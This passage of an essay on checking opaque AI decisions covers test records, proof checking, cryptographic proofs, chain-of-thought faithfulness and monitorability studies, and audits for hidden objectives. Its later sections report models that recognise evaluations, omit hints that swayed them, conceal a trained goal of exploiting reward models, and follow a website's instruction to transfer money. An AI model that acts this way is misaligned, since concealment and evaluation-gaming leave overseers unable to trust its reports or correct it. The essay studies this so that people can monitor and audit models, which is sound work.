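which is about 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. For larger numbers of tests, a good approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests.

If pharmacies used the program on ten million similar prescriptions, a failure rate at the upper limit of 0.1 per cent would mean about 10,000 failures. The real number could be far smaller, or zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the builders would need about three million tests without a failure.

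The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the builders had written 100 prescriptions and reworded each 30 times, the program might pass or fail all 30 versions of a prescription together. In that case the builders would have only 100 independent tests, and the limit would rise to about 3 per cent.

The limit also doesn't apply to prescriptions unlike those in the tests. Smart and colleagues describe a similar problem with dragonflies, which find water by looking for polarised light. This works until they come across a pool of oil, which polarises light even more strongly than water does, so they land in it and get stuck. Their long record of finding water is accurate, but their surroundings have changed.

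Durán thinks something similar happened to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. IBM presented it as a success in the United States, though reporters found that many of the company's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. Such disagreement is a good reason not to assume that an American record applies abroad, even though a recommendation that doctors disagree with isn't necessarily an error.

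Distribution shift can also happen when a system stays in one place. The data behind the FinRegLab credit models ended in March 2020, just as the pandemic began. A lender that used such a model in 2021 would have needed to find out whether the old patterns still held. Smart and colleagues therefore recommend checking regularly that a model still fits the people it serves.

Language models may behave differently in a test because they recognise it as one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. People scored 0.92. Recognising a test doesn't mean a model will behave differently in it, but the OpenAI and Apollo researchers who studied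 reward-seeking designed their experiment around the possibility that it might.

A model's ability to recognise tests could make its test record much less informative. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it does not detect a test. If it passes all 300, its failure rate in ordinary use could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or up to 100,000 failures in ten million decisions. Even that limit assumes that the 300 tests resemble real use, and the builders would have to know which 300 they were. A credit-scoring model cannot recognise tests, because it receives the same kinds of figures in a test as in a real application and computes the same function each time.

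### Accurate and still open to challenge

Smart and colleagues accept that a good record can justify believing an output, but deny that it can morally justify acting on the output when someone's freedom or livelihood is at stake. In their view, a morally justified decision must be open to challenge, and someone must be accountable for it. A prisoner whose risk score keeps him in jail can't give the model new information or argue with it about extenuating circumstances. The model may correctly predict how many people in a group of 10,000 the police will arrest again, but Smart and colleagues argue that this prediction can't explain why he in particular is likely to be one of them.

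They are right that accuracy alone doesn't give the prisoner a way to respond. They blame much of this on opacity, but a model that everyone can read may have the same fault. The short rule list that predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences doesn't account for his having since found a job and moved away from his old friends. A person with the power to depart from its prediction could consider those changes.

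Smart and colleagues therefore propose surrounding a model with a "moral wrapper" of carefully designed human procedures. If the loan applicant had missed payments because she was in hospital, such a procedure would let her explain this to someone at the bank who could change the decision. The bank could offer this without understanding how its model reached 14 per cent. However, the reviewer would have to decide how much her illness should change the estimate, and he couldn't tell from the model's overall accuracy whether it had already allowed for a temporary loss of income.

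## When can an answer be checked without following the reasoning?

A system's training objective and stated rules influence how it behaves, but they do not test any particular answer. For some questions, people have a test that every answer must pass. If the test separates right answers from wrong ones, a person can use it to decide whether to accept an answer without knowing anything about the system's training or reasoning.

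### Multiplying instead of factoring

Suppose a program reports that 8051 is 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the program found them. It may have tried every possible factor in turn, used the fact that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or guessed. The multiplication shows that the answer is right even if the program usually gets such questions wrong.

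Checking the factors of a large number is far easier than finding them. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from their product on existing computers.

Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the program's claim that both divide 8051, but it doesn't show that they are prime, which takes a few more divisions. If the program had reported that it could find no factors of a large number, there would be nothing to multiply. Programmers face the same limit when they use AI to look for security flaws. They can try out a flaw the system claims to have found, but they can't so easily test a claim that there are none.

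A test can also have gaps. A programmer might accept code because it passes 20 tests, but a program that only stored the 20 expected answers would pass them too. A system trained to pass such tests may learn to exploit the gaps.

### Testing a product of matrices

A test can use chance and still give a guarantee about a single answer. An example comes from matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, a computer combines each row of A with each column of B, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to test whether a matrix C really is the product AB:

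1. Make a column r of zeros and ones, tossing a coin for each entry.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two columns. If they differ, C is wrong. If they agree, start again with a new r.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the claimed product, C, has 51 as its last entry. If r is (0, 1), then B times r is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). C times r is (22, 51), so the test detects the error. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the test misses it. Of the four possible columns, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error.

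A wrong answer never has a better chance than that. Let D be the matrix of differences between AB and C. If C is wrong, D has an entry d that is not zero, in some row i and column j. The test misses the error only if D times r is zero throughout. Entry i of that column is

d × rⱼ + (a sum that does not involve rⱼ)

Once the other coins have landed, the sum cannot change, and switching rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by d. At most one of the two values can make the total zero, and each value has a probability of one half. A wrong product therefore passes one round with a probability of at most 1/2, and it passes 20 independent rounds with a probability of at most

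(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million. Each round takes about three million multiplications for the large matrices, so 20 rounds take about 6 per cent of the work of multiplying them again.

This guarantee is stronger than a good record. The program that passed 3,000 prescription tests might still fail on prescriptions unlike those in the tests. Freivalds' limit holds for any matrices, even ones chosen to deceive the tester, because the randomness comes from the coin tosses and not from the choice of cases. But the tester must toss the coins after receiving C. Someone who knew in advance that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C without being caught.

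### The four-colour theorem

In the same decade, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a theorem whose proof nobody could read in full. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and used a computer to check them, which took more than 1,000 hours.

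The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no person had surveyed the computer's part of the four-color proof. Mathematicians can normally survey a proof, meaning go through it and see that each step follows. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a proof. He thought that people who cite a computer are making the same kind of appeal, though with better grounds, because they know something about how computers work. Those grounds are still empirical, so he concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem is accepting a kind of experiment as part of mathematics.

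Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way of checking a proof and not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, a better way of checking could make up for a proof's length. Tymoczko still had a point about Appel and Haken's program, because they wrote it for this one problem and it might have contained mistakes.

### Checking every inference

Proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs written by people or machines in a formal language, greatly reduce that worry. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) explains that Lean, a widely used proof assistant, treats a proof as a kind of program. A proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean checks the proof by confirming that the program takes and returns the right kinds of thing.

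Aryal gives the example of proving in Lean that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The user writes one command that derives a ≤ c from the assumptions and another that uses the fact that any number at most c is also at most c + 1. Lean turns the commands into a complete proof in its own logic. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, then checks every step against a short list of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The kernel does not receive the commands or any record of how the user thought of them.

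In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in another proof assistant, Coq. It covered both the computer's part of the argument and the part that people could read. Mathematicians could now rely on a small general-purpose checker that others had used on many unrelated theorems, instead of a program written for one problem. Tymoczko could still say that their confidence in the checker rests on experience, but so does any reader's confidence that they haven't missed a mistake in a long proof.

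A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however clumsy. Aryal compared 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of machine-written mathematics with mathlib, a Lean library that hundreds of people wrote. Proofs often establish intermediate claims so that later steps can reuse them. These claims made 40 per cent of proofs longer in the OpenAI projects, compared with 13 per cent in mathlib. The extra length may make a proof tiresome to read, but it doesn't make the proof invalid.

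### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

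OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two others that depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company revised 14 more. OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected a formal version of the faulty argument before anyone published it.

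Human readers could not easily check hundreds of manuscripts themselves. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 that were close to his own field. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

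Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. The company had been more careful in August, when it released solutions to ten old problems. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs and that none of those proofs contained "sorry", a keyword that lets an author skip a step.

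If a mathematician only wants to know whether a theorem is true, a Lean proof gives her good evidence even when the manuscript that comes with it is unintelligible. The manuscript alone would give her very little evidence. If she wants to learn why the theorem is true, the manuscript may be useless to her even with the Lean proof.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A month earlier, on 8 September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down. About ten thousand AI agents worked on it and produced 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). They found a proof after 88 hours, and a second model wrote a Lean version in another 17. The agents wrote more than anyone could read, but anyone can check the proof by running Lean on that version instead.

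Someone who checks a formal proof by computer still has to trust the checker's kernel and the computer it runs on. She also has to make sure that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, such as an extra axiom that contains the conclusion, and that the formal theorem matches the problem mathematicians care about. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, lists four statements that would each settle the problem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* notes that by 20 September no outsider seemed to have announced completing these checks, including the check that OpenAI's formal theorems matched two of Clay's four statements.

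The comparison can go wrong over small details. Suppose a bank wants to prove that its software never lets a customer overdraw an account, and a programmer writes the requirement in Lean as

balance − withdrawal ≥ 0

where both amounts are natural numbers, meaning whole numbers from zero up. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement is true for every balance and every withdrawal, and Lean will accept a proof of it even if the software lets a customer with $3 take out $5.

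A valid formal proof also doesn't show that a written proof published beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked the model to put the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

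Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One step in the written paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

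The mismatch arises because a model that translates a proof keeps revising its Lean version until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards it for keeping the original argument. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the theorem, but a mathematician who used the paper's m + 4 result in her own work would be relying on a claim that the Lean proof doesn't cover.

Another program may not always be able to check that the two versions match. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, as has been known since the 1930s. This rules out a perfect translator, but a person can still compare one formal theorem with the problem it is supposed to settle, because the theorem may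 take only a page to state even when its proof takes a thousand.

A check also doesn't help the public if nobody outside the company can run it. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it, so other mathematicians had only the announcement to rely on.

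### Proving that one rule decided every case

Decisions about people rarely have a correct answer that anyone can confirm by calculation, but an official can still prove some facts about how she made them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) calls for computer systems to provide evidence of procedural regularity, which means that an organisation decided every case under the same announced rules. The paper points out that publishing a rule isn't enough. A traveller pulled aside for an airport search may still wonder whether staff followed the rule or singled him out. Publishing the records of every decision could show which happened, but it would expose other people's private data and might help criminals avoid detection.

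The paper proposes tools from cryptography and applies them to the American diversity visa lottery, which offers visas to people from countries that send few immigrants. In 2011 the State Department cancelled a year's lottery results because a programming error meant that about 90% of the winners had applied in the first two days.

One tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The organisation combines a document with a long random string, runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the document from the code, and the organisation has no practical way to produce a different document with the same code. When it reveals the document and the string, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the published code.

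In a small lottery with ten applicants, numbered 0 to 9, and one visa, the draw could go like this:

1. The agency fixes the numbered list of applicants, the rule for choosing a winner and a secret number, say 7. It publishes a commitment to all three.
2. Someone rolls a ten-sided die in public, and it lands on 6.
3. The agency adds the two numbers and keeps the last digit. Since 7 + 6 is 13, applicant 3 wins.
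4. The agency opens its commitment, and anyone can repeat the steps.

The agency could not have chosen 7 to help a friend, because it had to choose before the die landed. Someone who loaded the die would have needed to know the secret number to help a friend. The agency could refuse to open the commitment if it disliked the result, but everyone would see that it had refused.

Opening the commitment reveals the list of applicants, which the agency may have to keep private. The agency can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess,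 and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he has good reason to believe the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

Cryptographers have extended this idea to any calculation a computer can do, and they can replace the conversation with a single file that anyone can check. The visa agency could keep the list private and still publish a file proving that the committed rule, applied to the committed list and the public die roll, chose applicant 3.

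A bank could do the same for loans by committing to its learned function and sending each applicant a proof that this function, applied to her data, gave her score. The commitment would have to cover the weights, not just the training code. If every applicant's proof referred to the same commitment, a regulator would know that the bank had scored everyone with the same function, even if the bank kept that function secret.

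### A fixed rule can still be a bad one

Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy. A bank could commit to refusing everyone born in March, apply the rule without exception and prove that it had done so. It could also apply a sensible rule to the wrong person's credit file. The proof would be valid in both cases because it covers only the calculation.

The winner of a visa lottery has no better claim to the visa than the losers, so a loser who knows that the draw was random and that the agency followed the result has few grounds for complaint, apart from objecting to the use of a lottery at all. Someone refused a loan has more to ask about, because the bank claims that its score reflects something about her.

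Cryptographic proofs can verify some facts about what a rule contains. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit model ignores race. But the algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were did not use race either. A proof of this would have been correct but would not have revealed the bias to patients.

### Proofs about neural networks

Zero-knowledge proofs are hard to produce for neural networks because proving a calculation takes far more computing than the calculation itself. But most of a network's work is multiplying matrices, so methods related to Freivalds' test can do much of the checking. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove the whole calculation of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and did not reveal the parameters. Fifteen minutes would be too slow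 for a chatbot that answers in seconds, but a bank's model is much smaller. The network with 12,601 numbers needs only about 12,400 multiplications to score an applicant.

Such a proof would stop a company from advertising one model and secretly using a cheaper one, but it could not show that the model had learned the right thing. The 50 image classifiers that disagreed about the same photographs could each come with a valid proof, and so could the agent that ran past the coin, because each carried out its own calculation correctly.

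### The figure of 14 per cent

With these tools, the refused loan applicant could check her own data. She could also use a proof to verify that the bank had used the same function for her as for everyone else, that the function returned 14 per cent and that the limit was 10. These checks would not show whether 14 per cent was a good estimate.

To check an answer, a person needs something to compare it with. The product of proposed factors of 8051 can be compared with 8051, and the steps of a formal proof with the rules of logic. The estimate of the applicant's risk would have to be compared with whether she defaults in the following 12 months, which nobody knows when the bank decides. Waiting would not help much. If the bank gave her the loan and she repaid it, her repayment would be consistent with an estimate of either 5 or 14 per cent, because most borrowers at both levels repay. Only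 the results of many borrowers could show which estimate is more accurate, and the applicant would again have to ask which borrowers are enough like her.

Some opaque systems' answers can be checked without following the reasoning because the fact in question already exists. If a hospital doubts a model's finding that a scan shows cancer, it can take a biopsy before operating. The bank can't order a test like that, so it has to decide based on the estimate alone.

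## Is the reasoning a system shows better evidence than its rules?

When nobody can check an answer, people usually ask how the system reached it. The bank's scoring model could show the applicant only arithmetic. Suppose the bank replaced it with a language model that reads her application and writes out a chain of thought before estimating her risk. She could then read a page of plain English about her income, debts and missed payments. That page would be good evidence about the decision only if it were faithful, meaning that it described what actually produced the estimate.

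### Slipping a hint into the question

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's answer, so they can't compare the chain of thought with it. They get round this by supplying a cause themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
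4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions with six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Similarly, the bank's language model might raise the applicant's estimated risk because of her postcode, then write a page about her credit limit without mentioning the postcode.

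Both of those models date from early 2025. In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, most of them newer, and collected 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. The models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was little related to model size. The kind of hint mattered more than size. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

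DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier one, but this does not show that models became much more faithful in a year. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model itself may have changed. Comparisons within his test are safer, and DeepSeek's newer model did better than R1 in it. He did not test the closed flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

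### What counts as admitting it

Young scored the same chains of thought in two ways. The first method searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and, where it found none, asked a panel of three models. The second asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether each chain of thought depended on the hint to reach its answer. For hints about the professor's opinion, the pass rate was 97.3 per cent under the first method and 53.9 per cent under the second. A model that notes the professor's view and then claims to have reached the same answer independently would pass the first test but could fail the second.

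Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, deal with this by asking each question many times. If p₀ is the share of answers that match the hint when the hint is absent, and p₁ the share when it is present, the proportion of matching answers that the hint accounts for is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model picks the hinted option in 6 of 30 attempts without the hint (p₀ = 0.2) and in 24 of 30 with it (p₁ = 0.8). The hint then accounts for three quarters of the matching answers. The model would have given the rest anyway, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint in those cases leaves nothing out. Young asked each question once with each hint and once without, so he could not separate these answers from the ones the hint caused. His figures may make the models look somewhat less faithful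 than they are.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the different objection that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to consider an option it would have overlooked, and the model might then find an argument for that option and answer on that basis. The written steps would be incomplete, but they would still have produced the answer. This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a fabrication. But the applicant would find little comfort in it if the steps left out her postcode's role in the decision.

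She might not see the chain of thought at all. Young also searched the models' reasoning and their final answers to the user for words related to the hint. He found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning and 28.6 per cent of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Keyword searches are crude, but a gap this large suggests that a refusal letter written by the model would be much worse evidence than the reasoning behind it.

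### The reasons people give

Psychologists have found similar gaps in people's accounts of themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but about 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. In other experiments, people who had only heard about a situation tended to name the same causes as the people who had been in it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer why they did something from general beliefs about what makes people act, instead of observing the cause in themselves.

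Petter Johansson and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain choosing it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. When they missed a swap, they usually explained the choice without hesitation. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which could not have caused the original choice.

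Neither experiment shows that people always invent their reasons. The last pair of stockings may have looked best to the shoppers, in which case their reasons were true but left out why it looked best. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment in 2013 and had an interviewer help some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. Those participants detected about 80 per cent of the swaps. People can apparently give better accounts of their choices when someone questions them carefully.

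These experiments give some support to people who defend opaque machines on the grounds that humans are opaque too. But the participants explained their choices after making them, whereas a language model writes its chain of thought before it answers. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the chain of thought can help produce the answer in a way that a later explanation cannot.

### When a model has to write things down

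Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that on hard enough tasks, the reasoning a model writes out must be part of how it reaches its answer. Most leading language models are transformers, networks that pass information upwards through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. A result from an upper layer can get back to a lower one only if the model writes something down and reads it again. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a network has 80 layers that can each do one step. The model can do at most 80 steps in each pass through its layers, so it needs 13 passes and must write down a result at least 12 times along the way.

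Korbak and colleagues call a model's need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks the necessity to think out loud. This need doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes, but models learn from human text and by default use words much as people do. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity. A harmless chain of thought is then weak evidence that the model's reasoning was harmless, because the model could have done the important reasoning without writing it.

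The distinction helps explain the results with hints. A model can copy a professor's answer without a long calculation, so it can follow the hint without writing anything about it. Estimating the applicant's risk is probably easy in the same sense. A language model could give a figure straight after reading her application, and the text it writes would not have to include the real reasons for that figure.

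Guan and colleagues, at OpenAI, think complete faithfulness is the wrong thing to ask for. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 is 4, but a reader who knows this can still follow the work. They care about monitorability, which is how well a monitor (a person or another model) can predict some property of a system's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can see. In its basic form, their score is

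(share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 such tests. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and answers. Most of the leading models were fairly easy to monitor, especially when they reasoned at length. Asking a model follow-up questions also helped, more because of the reasoning it wrote in response than because of its answers. The weakest result came from a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear, a behavior that, like following a hint, takes little reasoning.

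The two lines of research conflict less than they appear to. A chain of thought can omit something that influenced an answer and still reveal a lot about a model's behavior during a long task, such as an attempt to get round a programming test. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often write down that they intend to misbehave. A monitor that catches most such cases is useful to a company that supervises millions of tasks. But a person who wants to know why a model refused her request has only one chain of thought to read, and she can't tell whether it leaves something out.

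### Readable reasoning can disappear

Korbak and colleagues also warned that monitorability could be fragile. For example, if a company rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable text that has less to do with how it reaches its answers. How far a reader should trust a chain of thought therefore depends partly on how the company trained the model.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card as calling the decrease "substantial". OpenAI's evidence came largely from adversarial tests, and its other tests suggested that Astra kept to safety and security restrictions better than Sol. But if a model's reasoning is harder to monitor, people who trust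 it have to rely more on its test record. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought.

Changes in design could also make a model's reasoning harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers more than once before producing a word. If the 80-layer network looped four times, it could do 320 steps before writing, and it would have to write down only three intermediate results for the 1,000-step problem instead of 12. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's steps at all, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning.

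Some evidence suggests that the decline isn't inevitable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied OpenAI's published tests to an experimental version of Google's Gemma with a different design, and found it about as monitorable as the ordinary version. However, the model never misbehaved in the one test of misbehaviour, so a monitor had nothing to detect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues took three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, and trained them further to strengthen the connection between the chain of thought and the output. This restored most or all of what the models had lost. Nobody has yet reported doing the same for a model like Astra.

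### Four teams and a hidden objective

Auditors can also inspect the network that produced the text. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on a language model whose hidden objective they already knew. They had trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, which are the scoring models that companies use in training, and to conceal this objective. The training included invented documents about such biases. One of the supposed biases was a preference for recipes with chocolate, and the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

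Four teams that didn't know the objective then had up to three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. Between them, they searched the data, probed the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

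This is encouraging for inspection, but the successful teams could both read the training data and look inside the network. The data included documents that described the biases, so a team could learn a lot from reading it without understanding the network's weights. Reading the data also gives far more detailed knowledge of the training procedure than a published statement of the objective would. Four teams are too few to show how much of the success came from the data and how much from looking inside the network. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have released their own version of the model, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others can test their methods on it.

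The tools did less well in a larger experiment. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every attempt. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts by chatting with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It had a second model write many different openings for the examined model to continue, and didn't look inside the network.

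Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped the investigator with some models and hindered it with others. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised its average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the hardest ones, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than without them. In the most striking case, it found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with either of two tools that only sampled the model's text. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use good evidence that a tool supplied.

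### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers had deliberately put the behaviours into all of those models, and such training can leave unusually clear traces inside a network. Ordinary faults may be harder to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigated it by editing the prompt. For example, when Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short function that picks a random number, it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

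The researchers then gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials the agent could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool describes internal activity in ordinary language, and its descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

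The experiment didn't test every way of looking inside a model, because the agent could read internal activity but not alter it. Transluce researchers had traced the 9.11 error to activity related to dates and Bible verses, and they confirmed the cause by suppressing that activity. As of 2026, interpretability can suggest causes and sometimes confirm them, but it can't reliably explain an ordinary decision. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses such tools on questions nobody can answer another way, including whether a model has recognised a test without writing that it has, and that it reports most of the results with caveats.

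The researchers also ran a version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison between participants and outsiders. They trained each of two models to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and also trained it on the same kind of data about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. The models seemed to have no special knowledge of why they did things, so asking one to explain itself may be no better than asking a well-informed outsider.

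### What each kind of evidence catches

Faithful reasoning traces would not have exposed the flaw in the hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Each trace would have led correctly from a patient's records to next year's costs, and a doctor could have read hundreds of them without noticing anything wrong. Knowing the training objective is a better way to catch mistakes like this, which affect every case in the same way.

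A reasoning trace is better than a system's rules for catching what goes wrong in a particular case. Korbak and colleagues mention a model that wrote that it was following a website's instructions to transfer money. Nobody could have predicted that transfer from the model's training objective, and a record of the payment alone might have looked harmless. But a monitor also needs a stated rule about whose instructions the model should follow. Without one, it might accept what the model wrote as a sensible explanation.

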